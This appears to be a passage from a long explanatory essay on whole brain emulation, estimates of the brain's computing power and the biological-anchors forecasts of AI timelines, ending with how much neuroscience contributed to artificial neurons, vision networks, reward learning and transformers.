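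Recording more neurons helps, but recordings alone do not always reveal how strongly neurons affect one another. For example, suppose neurons A and B always fire together and both connect to C, which responds with a strength of 10. A and B could contribute 5 each, or A could contribute 9 and B 1, and the recordings would be the same. Silencing A would distinguish the two cases, because C's response would fall to 5 in the first and to 1 in the second. A model that fits every recording can therefore still be wrong about the mechanism, so researchers need to interfere with neurons as well as observe them.

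Such data are scarce even for small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to catch individual electrical pulses. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain, and the zebrafish recordings capture only about one image a second. In mice, light scatters too much for microscopes to show single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Wiring data are easier to collect, because researchers can image dead tissue for years.

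### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

The difficulty of simulating the worm is the best-known argument against quick brain emulation. Scientists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and a home computer could easily simulate its roughly 300 neurons. OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal. Its model can produce basic crawling but cannot yet reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour, such as following a scent or learning from experience. The volunteers had measurements for only a few types of ion channel and borrowed values for others from different species. Signals in the model also ran only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm could not react to what its body was doing.

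BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closed that loop by simulating 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail inside a body with 96 muscles in a simulated fluid. The researchers checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings from real ones, then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. The simulated worm moved towards food in a realistic zigzag. Because the researchers tuned the model to match the recordings, the match is weak evidence that it works as a worm does. The zigzag is better evidence, as is a further test in which they removed the model's synapses or the fine branches of its neurons. Its overall activity broke down and it could no longer move forward properly.

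Others have tried to predict the worm's neural activity directly from data, without modelling its biology. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on combined recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Based on how the errors shrank with more data, they estimated that predicting about nine times as far ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

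Schons argues that critics read too much into the failure to simulate the worm, because the worm is unusually hard to record. Its body bends into circles and waves as it crawls, and its head swings almost twice its own width every second, which makes its neurons hard for software to track. Most of its neurons also seem to send smoothly varying signals, whereas human neurons send pulses. These difficulties are a good reason not to assume that a fly or a mouse will be proportionally harder to simulate. Still, the wiring diagram alone did little to help researchers predict the worm's behavior, and decades of work have not fully made up for the missing measurements.

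### What the fly models can predict

Work on the fly has been much more encouraging. In a model published in 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the FlyWire map to simulate more than 127,000 neurons of the adult brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The number of synapses on the map determines the strength of each connection, and a prediction of the chemical that the neuron releases determines whether the connection is exciting or inhibiting.

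The researchers adjusted just one number, which set how strongly every synapse acts. They chose it so that firing the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the feeding tube fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict the effects of activating or silencing other neurons involved in feeding and grooming, and compared the predictions with recordings and the behaviour of real flies. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 tests.

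That is strong evidence that in some circuits, the wiring determines most of what happens. The model had only one adjustable number, so the researchers could not have tuned it to fit 164 results. But feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to taste and touch, and the model's neurons were silent until stimulated, whereas a living fly's neurons are always active. The model also left out learning, most chemical signalling and the body. Shiu co-wrote the 2025 survey, which praises the results but lists these gaps. According to *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation*, Shiu has since moved to Eon Systems, a company that aims to emulate a human brain.

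In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 neurons that followed the measured wiring of the fly's visual system, and trained it to detect movement in clips from an animated film. Although they never trained it to imitate recordings of neurons, its simulated cells developed responses that experimenters had already found in living flies, such as a preference for movement in one direction. Much of this disappeared when the researchers scrambled the connections or gave them the wrong signs. The result suggests that a connectome and a good guess about what a circuit is for can be enough to predict many of its neurons' responses.

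The best simulated fly bodies have mostly been controlled by networks that were not copied from a fly's brain. In 2025, Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a body with 67 segments and realistic physics, including air resistance. It copied the walking and flight of real flies, including rapid turns, but an ordinary artificial neural network controlled it. Another group connected Lappalainen's model of the fly visual system to its own simulated fly, which then followed another fly. That comes closer to controlling a simulated body with mapped wiring, although only part of the brain came from the map.

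### Mouse simulations

Mouse models from 2025 simulate a brain in two very different ways without a complete map. For one of them, Eric Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network learned to predict each neuron's activity from the film, the mouse's eye position and its running speed. It learned a common core from eight mice, and the researchers could adapt it to a new mouse by retraining only the parts around the core. It also predicted responses to films not used in training, and its simulated neurons preferred the same orientations and positions in the image as the real ones.

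This network predicts the cortex very well but does not copy it, because it does not use the cortex's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues would call it a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, rather than an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one that the diary does not mention.

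The other approach starts from biology. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (November 2025) describes a simulation of the mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and intended for "virtual experiments". The model had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Since nobody has a synapse-level map of a whole mouse cortex, its builders had to fill in most of the wiring from averages and statistical rules. The run mainly tested whether a computer can handle that much detail at this scale, and did not establish whether the model behaves like a particular mouse's cortex.

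### The Human Brain Project

The most expensive attempt to simulate a human brain grew out of the Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, founded in 2005 to rebuild pieces of rat cortex in software. In 2009 he told an audience that people could build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission made his Human Brain Project one of its two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The project planned to gather the scattered findings of neuroscience and use them to simulate the whole human brain. It was also meant to lead to new medical treatments and new kinds of computer.

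In July 2014, less than a year after the project began, more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter that called its approach too narrow and its management poor, and threatened a boycott. Several hundred eventually signed. A mediator largely agreed with them. The project replaced its leadership, dropped simulating a human brain as its central aim, and turned to building shared tools. When it ended in September 2023, it had spent about €600 million, roughly two-thirds of it from the European Union. It produced detailed brain atlases, an online research platform called EBRAINS and thousands of papers, but did not simulate a human brain.

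By 2024, Markram's Blue Brain team in Lausanne had simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex with 14.2 billion synapses in a very detailed model. They had no connectome of that tissue, so they placed model cells at realistic densities, let them connect where their branches came close together, then removed connections until the totals matched measurements. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this produces a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense", whereas the actual circuit might follow rules that averages don't capture. The model's activity resembled that of living rats, but many different sets of connections might have produced the same activity.

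The Human Brain Project was not a fair test of Kurzweil's plan, because he had rejected such detailed copying as too slow. But it does show that money could not make up for missing data. When the project began, the worm C. elegans was the only adult animal with a complete connectome.

Researchers have since simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion simplified neurons for about five minutes of brain time, at 1/120 of real speed. They took the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, divided into cubes three millimetres wide that each cover hundreds of thousands of neurons. They gave each neuron an average of only about 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than it should have. The result is literally a computer model of a whole human brain, completed before 2027, but it is not the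 detailed model Kurzweil had in mind. More computing power would not supply the missing detail, which depends on measurements that nobody can yet make.

### A microprocessor as a test case

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether neuroscientists' usual methods would reveal how a brain works if they had complete data. They applied the methods to a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Atari video game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, worked out the connections among its 3,510 transistors and built an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every part at once, without noise, and damage any part at will.

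They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They first removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game when removed. Each transistor does a small part of some general operation, such as adding numbers, and that game happened to need an operation that the others did not. The logic of many brain studies would wrongly label the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong as "Donkey Kong transistors".

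They also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the last dot on the screen, as researchers look for neurons that respond to a particular sight. They found many, although no transistor is designed to handle brightness. Other analyses picked out real features, including the clock signal that synchronizes the chip's operations. None of them revealed how the chip fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next, which is how a computer engineer would explain the chip.

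One objection is that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. A chip uses the same circuits for every task, and a single broken transistor can stop everything. Brains keep working even though they lose cells all the time, and their regions specialise to some degree, so damage to a brain region can be more informative than damage to a transistor. Another objection is that video games make bad experiments. A competent experimenter would run very simple programs on the chip, such as one that adds two numbers, change one thing at a time and test a definite hypothesis. Neuroscientists work this way when they can, and most of what they know about vision came from such experiments.

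Both objections are fair, and they limit what the experiment proves. It shows that standard analyses can produce convincing-looking results about a system while missing how it works, and that more complete data do not fix this. It does not show that neuroscience cannot explain the brain. Kurzweil had expected understanding to follow soon after the data, but Jonas and Kording had all the data on the chip from the start, and analyzing it did not reveal how the chip worked.

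### A map, a running copy and an algorithm

The enthusiasts who reconstructed the 6502 processor had a map of the chip and a running copy, on which they could play the old games without understanding how the games worked. The same result for a brain would satisfy someone who wants whole brain emulation, but Kurzweil wanted to find the algorithm the brain uses.

Scientists can reach these goals in different orders. Worm researchers have had a map of the worm's nervous system for forty years but still lack a complete simulation of it. Watts, whose hearing model was Kurzweil's favourite example, got useful algorithms from decades of separate experiments, without a connectome of the auditory system. The order depends on what researchers already know about the circuit and how easily they can experiment on it.

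A map and even a rough simulation of a brain can speed up the search for an algorithm, because researchers can try thousands of experiments on a computer and take only the most promising to the laboratory. Shiu's team used the fly model this way to predict that a group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, suppresses feeding, then confirmed this in living flies. But this was one fact about a circuit biologists had already studied closely, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

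## How much computing power does a brain amount to?

The experts at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described agreed that a mind could run on something other than a brain, but they disagreed about how much more powerful the brain was than the largest computers. Their estimates ranged from a factor of a thousand to a factor of ten billion. The fastest machines then performed roughly 10¹¹ operations a second, so the low estimate implies at most 10¹⁴ operations a second for the brain and the high estimate perhaps 10²¹.

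The answer matters because Vinge and Kurzweil both tied the date of human-level AI to hardware that matches a brain. Vinge thought it probably foolish to expect such AI any earlier. In principle a weaker computer could run the same mind slowly, but he called that far-fetched. If the pessimists were right, he wrote, the singularity might never come, because hardware would stop improving before machines could take over designing it. The camps differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings, which would move the date by more than two decades even if computing power doubled every year.

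### Scaling up from the eye

Most people at the workshop accepted Hans Moravec's estimate of when computers would match the brain. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasoned as follows:

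1. The retina reports edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴.

That allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating the computing power needed to run efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons.

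The weak step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that he first scaled by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose tenfold.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, reviewed this and other methods for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, found that reasonable ways of scaling up from the retina give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. He also noted that the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and signalling that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use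 around 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, but they may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith put most weight on a different method, which counts the signals that neurons send. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thought an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That would mean 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals reach synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Working out when each neuron fires takes about as many operations again. Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ falls inside this range.

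The range is wide because nobody can reliably measure how a neuron in a behaving animal turns its inputs into outputs, so nobody knows how much detail a model needs. The figure could be higher if the exact timing of pulses matters. One very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would imply about 10²¹ for a whole brain. The figure could also be lower, because neurons are noisy and many do overlapping work. Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower figure stronger. He also expected the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, to add little to the total, mostly because they are slower or less precise. Those signals could still matter a lot to behaviour, as they do in the worm.

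| Method | Operations per second for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Moravec's retina, scaled by size | 10¹⁴ |
| Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Counting signals at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Comparing image-recognition programs with the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit for ordinary arithmetic on the brain's energy supply | 7 × 10²¹ |

The visual-cortex figures depend on guesses about how much of the brain's capacity goes into recognising images, and Carlsmith called his guesses "very made-up". The last row comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do only a limited amount of it per second. The brain may not compute that way, so the limit is not strict, but several experts were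 confident that the brain needs far less computing power than the limit allows.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, enough memory, and connections fast enough to keep the processors busy. On the same assumptions, he gave less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He compared the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are sufficient, though a better design might need fewer.

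### Simulating the biology

Copying the biology itself takes much more computing power. In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute published a roadmap for whole brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They listed eleven levels of detail and estimated when a million dollars would buy a computer able to simulate a human brain at each level in real time. Each level has an earlier date, which assumes that prices fall as fast as they had for supercomputers, and a later one, which assumes the slower trend for ordinary computers.

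| Level | What the simulation tracks | Operations per second | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Individual pulses and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels throughout each cell | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Level 5 plus the concentrations of many chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
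| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

Most of the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. At level 4, the computer updates 10¹⁵ synapses a thousand times a second, using ten operations each time, whether or not a signal has arrived. Carlsmith's method counts only the signals that do arrive, which is the main reason his figures are lower. (Multiplying Sandberg and Bostrom's own numbers gives 10¹⁹ for level 4, so the 10¹⁸ is probably a slip. It shifts the dates by only four to six years.)

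More efficient equations could reduce the computing power needed to simulate a brain. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of a neuron takes 1,200 operations per millisecond of simulated time. A simpler model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and reproduces at least as many kinds of firing behaviour. Nobody knows whether such simplifications would preserve everything that matters in a whole brain.

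Sandberg and Bostrom's plan also assumes that detail below some level can be left out. Engineers can copy a computer's logic without simulating the currents in its wires, because the logic does not depend on their exact values. In turbulent water, however, small eddies affect large ones. If the brain resembles turbulence at every scale, emulation is infeasible. If it resembles the computer, the computing power needed depends on the level at which detail stops mattering.

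More detailed levels also need more computing power but less understanding of the brain. Simulating its molecules would take little theory of how it thinks but an impossible amount of arithmetic, while a program that captures only its methods could run on modest hardware once somebody had worked those methods out. This is why estimated dates for human-level AI can differ so much between emulation and reverse-engineering.

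### Running a mind and training one

All these figures are for running a mind that already exists, not training one. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that takes about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. In 1998 Moravec expected the two jobs to be done separately, with large computers at the factory processing the training data and copying the results into many robots with modest processors.

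Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain to forecast when transformative AI might be developed. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020, and when someone could afford it. The "biological anchors" are quantities from nature that might indicate how much computation is needed.

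The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. Cotra raised the middle estimate about a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, partly because AI learns less efficiently than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. Babies may also be born with useful expectations, about faces for example, that a network has to learn.

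For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons, some 600 million years ago. Tiny animals account for most of the total. About 10²¹ worm-sized creatures alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ operations a second for 10¹⁶ seconds, would perform about 10⁴¹ operations in total. Re-running evolution could take even more, because it would also require simulating the world in which the animals lived.

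Cotra gave most weight to three neural-network anchors, which assume that engineers scale up ordinary networks to roughly the size of a brain. The formula is:

training operations = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and H is how many seconds of experience it takes to find out whether an action worked. P is the number of adjustable parameters, and K and α describe how many examples a network of that size needs. Cotra's middle values were about 10¹⁶ for F and 3 × 10¹⁴ for P. Suppose for simplicity that the network needs one example per parameter. The total is then 3 × 10³⁰ operations if each example lasts a second, and about 10³⁸ if each lasts a year. Cotra's own middle estimates ran from 10³¹ to 10³⁸, and H was the largest source of uncertainty.

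The genome anchor uses the same formula but sets P at 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. With one five-year example per parameter, that gives about 10³³. Cotra doubted that engineers could soon design anything so compact, and Kurzweil's argument from the genome has the same problem.

### How the anchors look in 2026

Cotra's combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In February 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, followed up with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which compares the forecast with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices. She had expected better algorithms to cut the computation needed by about 30 per cent a year, but the real gain was about threefold a year. Her 30 per cent estimate came mainly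 from a study of how little computation networks needed to match an image classifier from 2012. That was an easy target by 2020, and efficiency improves faster on tasks at the frontier.

Effective computing power, which counts both added computation and better algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's assumptions implied about 3.6-fold. At constant rates, a trillion-fold increase takes about 22 years at the slower pace and under 12 at the faster one. When the forecaster John Crox put Epoch's numbers into an updated version of Cotra's model, the expected date for AGI moved to 2030.

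Labs seldom publish the size of their largest training runs, but it can be roughly estimated from the same growth rates. GPT-3 took somewhat over 10²³ operations in 2020, and training computation has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026 would have used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. That is hundreds of times the computation a brain performs in a lifetime by Carlsmith's best guess, and more than a lifetime's worth even if the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second.

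Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison also counts six years of better algorithms, which brings the largest runs to a few times 10²⁹. That is more than a hundred times the raised lifetime anchor, yet these runs have not yet produced changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, so Cotra was right to distrust that anchor. The lowest neural-network estimate is perhaps thirty to a hundred times larger than these runs, and growth at the recent pace would close that gap in about two years. The evolution anchor is still more than eleven orders of magnitude away.

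One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, which matches Carlsmith's best guess for running a mind. Newer chips are several times faster. Reaching 10¹⁷ operations a second would take a hundred H100s, and reaching 10²¹ would take a million.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought this whole way of forecasting was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 dialogue with partly imaginary versions of other forecasters, he argued that the date of AGI depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these on a graph. As knowledge grows, AGI requires less computing power, and estimates of the brain's computing power don't show how quickly that requirement falls.

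He also argued that brains and machines use computation too differently for a comparison to help. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, comparing operations seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains use them. He was confident that a well-designed mind could need fewer operations than a brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of operations at once, while a fast chip could often do the same work with fewer operations in sequence.

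The comparison with watts is too strong. More training computation has made AI systems better in a fairly regular way, while a computer's electricity use is a poor guide to what it can do. One can also defend the anchors as rough bounds on the computation needed, without treating any of them as the true figure. But Yudkowsky was right about where such a forecast would fail. Cotra's largest error was about the growth of knowledge, the part she had researched least.

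Alexander gives Yudkowsky partial credit. Yudkowsky had expected a new kind of AI to make the calculations irrelevant, and as of early 2026 none had. But he had also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first, so AGI would come sooner either way. The 2030 estimate from Crox's corrected model is encouraging for Cotra's method, but the method will count as a success only if AGI arrives around then.

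### What hardware parity predicted

Supercomputers matched the brain's computing power long ago by most of these estimates. According to Moravec, several had passed 10¹³ operations a second by the early 2000s. The Roadrunner machine at Los Alamos passed 10¹⁵ in 2008, and Japan's Fugaku, at 4 × 10¹⁷, exceeded the top of Carlsmith's main range in 2020. Human-level AI did not arrive in any of those years. Moravec had foreseen part of the reason. He doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million machine to making one artificial human when millions of real ones were available, and he expected human-level AI to come only once hardware was cheap.

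Moravec forecast in the late 1990s that a $1,000 personal computer would reach 10¹⁴ operations a second by about 2030. A $2,000 graphics card reached that speed in January 2025, so he was nearly right about the hardware. He was also right in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get access to better computers. Hardware parity with the brain gave a reasonable earliest date for human-level AI and the right few decades, but it could not give the year on its own, because estimates of the brain's computing power put parity in different decades.

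It also measured the wrong machine, because a computer with the power of one brain would need 32 years to do as much computation as a brain does while growing up, and no company would wait that long. To finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in three months, a data centre has to sustain about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 60,000 brains at Carlsmith's best guess. Vinge had expected hardware to exceed the brain's power while programmers experimented, but the extra power was needed even for a single successful run.

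## How much did neuroscience give to the AI that exists?

Neuroscience gave AI several of its founding ideas, including the artificial neuron, the layered vision network and learning from reward. Engineers took these from fairly simple experiments and theories, not from detailed brain scans. The methods that later made neural networks powerful came mainly from mathematics and engineering: an efficient way to train networks with many layers, a new design for processing text, and training on enormous amounts of data.

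### The artificial neuron

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts represented a neuron's activity as a statement that is either true or false, because a real neuron either sends a pulse or does not. Their model neuron fires when enough of its inputs fire at about the same time, unless any inhibiting input is active. A neuron with two inputs computes "A and B" if it needs both to fire, and "A or B" if it needs only one. They proved that networks of these neurons could compute a wide class of logical expressions.

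McCulloch and Pitts knowingly simplified by assuming that a network's structure never changes, although they described learning as a lasting change in the nervous system. They argued that a fixed network can be mathematically equivalent to one that learns, but said this equivalence did not explain how learning works.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 learned by adjusting the weights of its connections according to whether its predictions were right. It drew on the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use.

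The neurons in today's networks still follow this plan. Each one multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. With inputs of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and −0.4, the total is 0.6. One common function leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because the output can be any value from zero up, it is closer to a biological neuron's firing rate than to a single pulse.

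This leaves out most of what a neuron does. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls the 1943 framework "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. He gives the example of a maggot neuron that signals how far the body has stretched and has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. A modern network needs five to eight layers of artificial neurons to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

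### Layered vision networks

Engineers borrowed most directly from the brain when they built networks for vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Cells they called simple responded to a bar of light at a particular angle in a particular place. Complex cells also responded best to one angle, but the bar could be anywhere within a small area. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that each complex cell probably collects signals from several simple cells that respond best to the same angle in slightly different places.

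In *Neocognitron* (1980), Fukushima turned this into a working program. Each "S-cell" detects a feature at one location, and each "C-cell" responds if any of a group of neighbouring S-cells detects that feature. The program stacks several pairs of S-cell and C-cell layers, so later cells respond to larger and more complicated shapes. After training, each cell in the last layer responded to one pattern wherever it appeared in the image.

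Fukushima admitted that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", since some complex cells receive signals that bypass the simple cells. He also assumed that all S-cells that detect the same feature have identical connections, shifted to different places, and said that nobody knew whether real synapses develop this way. Hubel and Wiesel's data cast doubt on this, because simple cells varied in the shape and size of the area they responded to.

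Assuming that every place in an image can use the same weights turned out to be very useful to engineers, although the brain probably doesn't share weights this way. Suppose a network looks for a feature in 5-by-5 patches at 10,000 places in an image. It must learn 250,000 weights if every place has its own, but only 25 if they all share one set.

Modern convolutional networks keep the shared weights and the alternation between detecting and pooling. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces how these networks spread. A small one learned to read handwritten digits in 1989. In 2012 the eight-layer AlexNet, trained on more than a million examples, far outperformed its rivals at sorting images into a thousand categories. Lindsay concluded that the basic features neuroscientists had found could support vision, but only with suitable learning methods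 and data. The engineers who later improved these networks were trying to raise benchmark scores and did not much care whether the results resembled a brain.

### Learning from reward

The idea of reinforcement learning came from experiments on animal behaviour, beginning with Pavlov's work and Edward Thorndike's studies of cats escaping from puzzle boxes. Later experiments showed that animals learn mainly when something surprises them. If a rat already knows that a light means food and an experimenter adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound.

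In the early 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal difference learning, which extends this principle to events that unfold over time. The program keeps an estimate, V, of the future reward it expects from its present situation. At each step it calculates its prediction error:

δ = r + γ·V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If things turn out better than expected, δ is positive and the program raises its estimate for the situation it was in.

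Suppose a light always comes shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. At first the program predicts no reward, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light raises the predicted reward from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 now occurs when the light appears. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

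Wolfram Schultz found the same pattern in monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation. Before training, most of these neurons fired a burst when the monkey received juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light that came before the juice and no longer reacted to the juice itself. When the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at exactly the moment it was due.

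The match is striking, but temporal difference learning came first. It drew only loosely even on research into behaviour. Sutton and Barto wrote about conditioning in 1981 and again in 1990, using largely the same animal data, but only the later work used temporal difference learning. They had found the method in the years between by working out what problem a learning machine has to solve.

The match has also become less exact. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the basic finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but note that many dopamine neurons behave differently depending on where in the brain they send their signals. The timing doesn't fit the standard algorithm either, in which the response to the cue and the dip at a missing reward should develop together. In a recent experiment, *Duration between rewards controls the rate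 of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, dopamine responses to the cue appeared after about 25 trials in which the reward did not come, but the dips took about 107.

One later borrowing went in the usual direction, from brain theory to machine. Google DeepMind's Atari-playing program stores its past experiences and retrains on them, so that it doesn't learn only from its latest moves. According to Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, this came directly from a theory that the hippocampus, a memory region, replays recent events to the cortex during sleep and rest. They worked at DeepMind, so they were well placed to know the idea's origin but also had an interest in the answer.

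### Backpropagation, transformers and internet text

Researchers could not train networks with many layers until they had a way to tell which of thousands or millions of weights had caused a mistake. Backpropagation solved this by applying the chain rule of calculus, starting from the output and working back. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input of 1 by a weight a = 2 and then by a weight b = 3. The output is 6, but the right answer is 5, so the squared error is 1. Raising a by 0.01 would increase the error by about 0.06, and raising b by 0.01 would increase it by about 0.04. Training therefore lowers both weights, with a slightly larger reduction for a. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight affects the error in a single backward pass.

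Paul Werbos described backpropagation in the 1970s, and a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made it widely known. Quanta Magazine says it was not directly based in neuroscience, and neuroscientists do not agree on how a brain could send such precise error signals backwards. Still, Hassabis and colleagues point out that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to see what the method meant for intelligence. They were interested because they thought the mind arises from networks of simple units, while most AI researchers then preferred logical rules.

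Today's language models rely on the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its main operation, attention, lets each word draw information from other words. For every word, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the other words' keys, then mixes their values, giving more weight to better matches. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the word "are" might draw mostly on "keys" and little on "cabinet", which helps the network get the grammar right.

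Whether the attention mechanism in transformers came from the brain is disputed. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) says that attention in the brain loosely inspired it. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that it is not what most cognitive neuroscientists mean by attention, because it measures relationships between pairs of words and does not focus processing according to expectation or will. The calculation would also be awkward for neurons, because it multiplies one set of activities by another, while most neural networks multiply activities by connection strengths. A transformer also takes in a whole passage at once and labels each word with its position, while people hear words one after another. AI researchers seem to have borrowed only the general idea of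 selecting what is relevant.

The third ingredient was scale. Companies improved language models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data with more computing power. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and backpropagation adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. The text comes from the internet and other collections of writing, and the training uses no brain measurements.

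### The bitter lesson

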